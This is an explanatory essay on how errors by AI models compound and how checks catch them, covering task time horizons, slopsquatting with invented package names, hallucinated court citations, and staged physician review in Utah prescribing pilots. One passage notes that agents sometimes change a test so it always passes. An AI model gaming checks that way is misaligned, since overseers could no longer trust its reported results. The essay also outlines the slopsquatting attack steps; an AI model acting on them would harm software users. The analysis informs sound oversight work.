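An agent can act on a false statement before anyone reads it. If the pension office's agent enters a wrong birth date for the schoolteacher and calculates her pension from it, someone later has to find the error, correct the record, recalculate the pension and write to her again. The wrong date is also now in the office's files, so the next model that looks her up will repeat the error even though it copies the record correctly.

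### The arithmetic of many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. If an automatic check repairs nine in ten errors without adding any of its own, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time.

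The same formula gives the longest task that a system can complete with a chosen probability s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as:

number of steps ≈ ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

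Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it can feasibly complete ten times longer. Requiring a 99% chance of completing the whole task, instead of 50%, shortens that task about 69-fold.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

### When one error leads to another

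Errors that cluster in a few tasks lower the overall success rate less than errors spread evenly. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets a tenth of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors on the other tasks. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, and it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. The failures are worse, with about ten errors each, and a second attempt will not help if the agent misunderstands the task again.

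A model's own mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

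The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so part of the decline came from the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion weights, but they still did worse after wrong answers. This may be because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

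Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. But an agent can't always delete its history, since it may need to know which letters it has already sent.

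Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. Adding numbers is far simpler than most work, in which an agent also has to choose its actions. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, such as online shopping.

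### Time horizons and recovery from mistakes

Agents often recover from errors. If a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and fix the fault, so the mistake delays the task but does not ruin it. The best evidence that simple compounding is too pessimistic comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

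Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to complete a 27-hour task. If any single error made the task fail, the agent would need 99.93% accuracy per action to succeed half the time. Models may be that accurate at simple actions, but they probably also succeed partly by recovering from errors. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

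Results at different success rates also differ from what simple compounding would predict. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If every extra minute carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. METR instead fits a curve in which each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion. The table compares the constant-risk model with a curve of METR's kind drawn through both published figures.

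| Length of task for a human | Success rate, same risk every minute | Success rate, curve of METR's kind |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks than simple compounding predicts, and probably better on long ones. The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

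A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is reliable enough to work unchecked. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because these would require many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be about five hours. This estimate is rough because the newer models were tested on different tasks.

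The horizon describes how long a task would take a skilled person who is new to the project, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish several times faster than that person would. An employee who knows the project might also need much less time than METR's contractors did.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's previous task set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on that set, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treated human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than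 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

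### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Dasu and colleagues tested requests designed to trick models into using packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026, first posted in May and revised in November) measured how often models invent packages when requests contain no such trap. Five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions, half from the website Stack Overflow and half written by language models.

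Non-existent packages made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the best model's rate was also 3.6%, while open models averaged 21.7%. The open-weight model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed but the best rate has not improved. Neither Claude model used extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

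An invented name is fairly harmless while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails and the agent gets an error message. The danger comes from an attack called slopsquatting:

1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the packages they invent.
2. The attacker registers malicious code under those names. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.
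3. Later, a model gives one of the names to a programmer or an agent.
4. The installation now succeeds, and the malicious code runs.

The attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly, since a name produced once is of no use to an attacker. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so a single registration could reach users of all five. Outsiders cannot register some of these names, because they belong to a group reserved for an organisation. The overlap also makes one model a less reliable check on another, since both may invent the same package. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character, which makes them easy to overlook.

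About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented package names had been registered. At least one contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. If 4% of package mentions are invented and about 1.1% of those names are then registered, roughly one mention in 2,300 leads to a newly registered package. The risk to one programmer is small, but a million installations would include more than 400 of these packages.

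A programmer who reads the suggestion can look the package up before installing it. An agent with permission to install software can install the package before anyone checks it, and the malicious code may then gain access to the same files and passwords as the agent. Churilov did not test agents, and agents that search for documentation first may invent fewer package names.

Ordinary software can look up each package name in the registry before installing it. Six months after the models answered, this would still have caught about 99% of the invented names. Most of those installations would have failed anyway, but an early lookup also keeps the name out of a project's list of required packages. Otherwise, an attacker might later register the name, and another computer might install the package from that list. The remaining 1% are the dangerous ones, and a lookup that checks only whether a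 name exists would miss them.

To remove most of the danger, the software also has to check when the package was created and whether it appears in a database of known malware. It can then hold new packages for review, or allow only those on an approved list. None of these checks shows that a real package is the right one for the job.

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. A Python package may have one name in the registry and another in code. Programmers install PyYAML, for example, but import it as "yaml". Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code of this kind as invented. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

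### Which errors come to light by themselves

Software work suits agents partly because many mistakes in it produce an error message or a failed test. Mathematics has proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. But each kind of check catches only some errors.

| Automatic check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates code for the computer | A missing bracket | A formula that adds tax twice |
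| Software test | A wrong result in a tested case | A wrong result in a case nobody tested |
| Proof checker | A step that does not follow | A valid proof of a different statement from the one intended |
| Registry lookup | A package nobody has registered | A malicious package under an invented name |

An agent may also satisfy a check without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that it always passes. METR therefore has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon. It has also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

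Some errors produce no warning, because a program can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

The November results show the same weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at such tasks too, as METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Still, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of work that depends on judgement.

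Many office tasks have nothing like a compiler to catch errors. An agent that orders the wrong part or emails the wrong customer gets the same confirmation as one that makes no mistake. Developers can add some checks, such as a spending limit, or have the agent work on a copy of the records and apply the changes only after the checks pass. Software at the pension office could reject a birth date that makes the schoolteacher 140 years old, but it would miss an error of three years unless it could compare the date with her birth certificate.

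## Who checks the output and what a mistake costs

The pension office could pay a clerk to compare every birth date with a certificate. Whether that is worth the money depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors the clerk would catch, and what an uncaught error costs. A simple formula combines these:

expected harm per use = error rate × share of errors not caught × cost of an error + cost of checking

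Suppose a model gets 5% of its outputs wrong in three different jobs. All the other figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Use | Cost of an uncaught error | Cost of a check | Errors the check misses | Expected harm, unchecked | Expected harm, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft advertisement | $50 | $5 | 20% | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Court filing | $20,000 | $300 | 10% | $1,000 | $400 |
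| Drug dose | $500,000 | $20 | 10% | $25,000 | $2,520 |

The advertiser does better without the check, because it costs more than the errors it prevents. The lawyer should check every filing, and the hospital should check every dose. Even with the check, the hospital's expected harm of $2,520 per dose is far too high, so it also needs a more accurate model or another check. If a second pharmacist caught 90% of the errors that the first one missed, the figure would fall to $290. That assumes the two pharmacists miss errors independently, which is doubtful if both find the same kind of mistake hard to see.

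The formula uses the average harm from an error, although most wrong doses do little damage and a few kill. It also combines gains and harms that fall on different people, since the hospital saves the pharmacist's time but the patient suffers the overdose.

### When an answer is worth giving

The same costs determine how confident a model should be before it answers. The rule for setting penalties in grading, where a right answer earns one point, extends to real gains and losses. If a right answer gains B, a wrong one loses L and abstaining brings neither, answering is worthwhile only when the probability c of being right satisfies:

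c > L/(L + B)

Suppose a correct output saves $20 of work on the advertisement, $1,000 on the filing and $50 on the dose. Without checks, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 71% for the advertisement, 95.2% for the filing and 99.99% for the dose. A single threshold of 95% would withhold many useful slogans and let through far too many wrong doses.

Checking lowers the confidence threshold. If the lawyer's $300 check catches 90% of wrong drafts, the average loss from a wrong draft falls from $20,000 to $2,000. A draft is then worth having at about 77% confidence, while the dose would still need 99.94%.

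Abstaining can also do harm, for example when a doctor needs a figure within minutes. If the size of that harm is A, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(L + B). These thresholds don't help if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, as it may be on unfamiliar material.

### Invented cases in court filings

Two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline decided in New York in June 2023, used ChatGPT for legal research. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases.

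The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has since collected such decisions in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The database held 129 cases around the end of May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 719 by January 2026 (Social Science Space, *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*, 2026) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026.

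Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. But new cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin, the researcher in the title, attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. Vaquill (2026) recorded a total of 2,184 on 10 October, so the database grew by 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases belong to the quarter that began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as more decisions are found.

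A running total can only grow, so its growth doesn't show whether models are improving. Even the number of new cases can rise while models improve, if use grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, if lawyers and litigants go from using AI for 10,000 filings a year to 100,000, and the share containing an invented case falls from 1% to 0.2%, the number of such filings doubles from 100 to 200. Courts may also look harder for invented cases once they expect them, and their decisions come months after the filings.

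People also come across AI answers without choosing a research tool. A senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian also noted that most of the year's errors came from people without legal qualifications representing themselves. They have no colleague to check their work and often no access to a legal database.

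Courts have responded very differently to similar errors:

| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| A brief with many wrong and some hallucinated citations, in a US federal appeals court | A reminder to take care, though one judge wanted sanctions |
| A motion with AI errors, which the judge partly granted | A $1,000 fine and a three-hour course |
| 23 invented citations in a New York appeal, many filed after a warning | A $5,000 sanction |
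| Fictitious citations in three filings in an insurance dispute | Removal from the case and up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs |

These examples come from UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* and Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In the New York appeal, the lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court was not impressed. Even 99% accuracy would not be enough for a long brief. If each of 30 citations has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 26% chance that at least one is.

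A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that invented cases waste the other side's and the court's time and money. A lawyer who considers only the likely fine ignores this harm and will check too little. An order to pay the other side's costs is a better incentive to check than a fixed fine, because the amount depends on how much work the error caused.

Human lawyers make citation errors too. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), a study of millions of US filings from 2015 to 2025 found that about 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before generative AI, and detected no spike. The steady rate does not show that hallucinated citations are rare, because software cannot easily tell an invented case from a real one with a mistyped volume number. If invented cases had risen from nothing to 0.2% of citations,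 the total would have risen only from 6% to 6.2%.

Sobel, Liu and Park distinguish between whether a citation leads to a real authority and whether it describes that authority defensibly. Looking up the case only checks that it exists. In a Delaware dispute described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer who had used AI to revise a brief filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Confirming in a database that the cases exist would not reveal those inaccuracies.

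### Consultancy reports and scientific papers

In court, the opposing lawyer has a reason to check every citation, but a consultancy's client usually has nobody in that role and relies on the firm's reputation. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system, after an outside academic noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

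In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) that a publication by another large consultancy was full of hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero about rising citation errors. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it benefits from such warnings.

Checking whether references exist costs little compared with such fees. At two minutes each, 150 references would take five hours. Checking whether each source supports the claim would take much longer, and HalluHard showed that unsupported claims can remain common even when the references are real.

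Reviewers of scientific papers rarely look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. Preprint moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them. The 2025 estimate is about 0.13% of all the references audited, but a larger share of that year's. A rise of that size would be hard to see against the 6% rate of defective citations in court filings, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

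### Members of the public with medical questions

The error rate of a model tested alone can be far lower than the error rate of people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home must decide what to do about their symptoms, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant.

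The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any method they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
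|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people who used a model. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because users described the symptoms incompletely. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in seven of those. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final lists. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

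Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would not have revealed these problems. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but the people using it scored below 20%. When language models played the patients instead, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

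Developers have since replaced all three models, and a newer one might generate better questions before giving an answer. The participants were also reading about invented symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe theirs in more detail or in less. Even so, given the gap, a hospital that wants to offer a chatbot to patients has to test it with patients rather than infer the error rate from the model's exam results.

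### Whether professionals catch the errors

Professionals should be better than the public at checking outputs, but they can still accept wrong ones or reject right ones. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies the AI alone did better than the professionals using it, so they must have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

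A reviewer who defers to an AI system can also let its mistakes through. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. Even the experts often followed a suggestion they would probably have rejected had they read the mammogram without it. Doctors checking a written summary may behave differently from radiologists judging images.

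AI can still help people with some training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model gave the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students benefited when the model was right, but these results don't show whether they would notice its errors.

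A more accurate model can make its reviewers less careful. Suppose the error rate of a model used in patient care falls from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer, who now sees fewer errors, starts missing half of them instead of a tenth. Either way, 0.5% of outputs contain an uncaught error, so the better model has not made patients safer.

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by putting known mistakes among the outputs and counting how many they leave uncorrected. Airports test security screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Showing reviewers the source before the model's answer may also help, because they can form their own view first.

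### Information for voters

Most people who ask a chatbot about a voting deadline have nobody else checking the answer, and they cannot fix a missed deadline afterwards. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions taken from Google's search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

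Accuracy varied more by product than by question. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Language also mattered, with 32% of voting questions in Spanish getting a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

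The objection is reasonable because an API gives access to the model without everything the company adds to its public product. AlgorithmWatch had found a large difference between the two before German state elections. Through the API, 45% to 60% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate, but the public chatbot blocked nearly all election questions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* recounts that AI companies raised the same point about an earlier American test. In the 2026 dispute, publishing the comparison of the two sets of answers would show how much the interface mattered. API results are still relevant to voters if other companies build election tools on the same interface.

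In another test, in September 2026, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of responses to general questions in English as flawed. This figure is not comparable with the 13.9% because it includes incomplete answers as well as inaccurate ones.

Chatbots may still leave people better informed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who used them to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. Chatbots could do this and still get deadlines wrong often, because a model can explain a party's tax policy well but give last year's registration date. Following a link to the election office takes the voter about a minute and removes most of the risk of a wrong deadline.

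### Loosening the checks in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The later reviews can reveal errors but cannot always prevent harm, because a patient may already have started treatment.

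Utah has also run pilots for renewing prescriptions, with set standards that the system must meet. Legion's physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with agreement above 99% required, before moving to monthly samples. In an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Starting again for each class is sensible, because good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence of how the system will do with another.

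Small samples give weak evidence about rare errors. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Result of the review | Highest error rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3% |
| No errors in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 cases, the most Legion may have | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in the next 1,000, the most Legion may have | 1.6% |

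Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 2,000. There is a 78% chance that it would treat 500 patients without making one, and it would take about 6,000 clean cases to rule out such a rate. The Nolla pilot can loosen its checks sooner partly because the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm an error can do, but the same numbers would be poor grounds for letting a system prescribe blood thinners.

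Agreement with physicians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a physician who sees the system's choice first may accept it, as the radiologists did. In a better test, physicians decide without seeing that choice, and evaluators count disagreements by how serious they are and follow up patients for side effects. If the developer changes the model or a new kind of patient joins, the earlier reviews no longer describe the system in use, and the checks should return to a stricter stage.

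In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot despite its staged checks. The state had agreed to the pilot without consulting the board, which argued that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Comparing the system's decisions with a physician's would not reveal that problem if the physician sees only the same renewal form. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review.

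### Who is liable for a false answer

Liability determines who pays for a mistake. In *Mata*, the court held the lawyers responsible for what they had signed. When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer, the company may have to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

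The developer of a general chatbot has a stronger defence, at least in one American case. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, citing the warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and finding that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. The journalist had checked the accusation and never published it. A different reader might have repeated it, so the ruling does not show that developers would win every such case.

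The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its system's outputs cause. A patient injured by a wrong prescription can therefore still seek compensation from the company, which gives Nolla a financial reason to keep checking outputs after the state's required reviews become less frequent.
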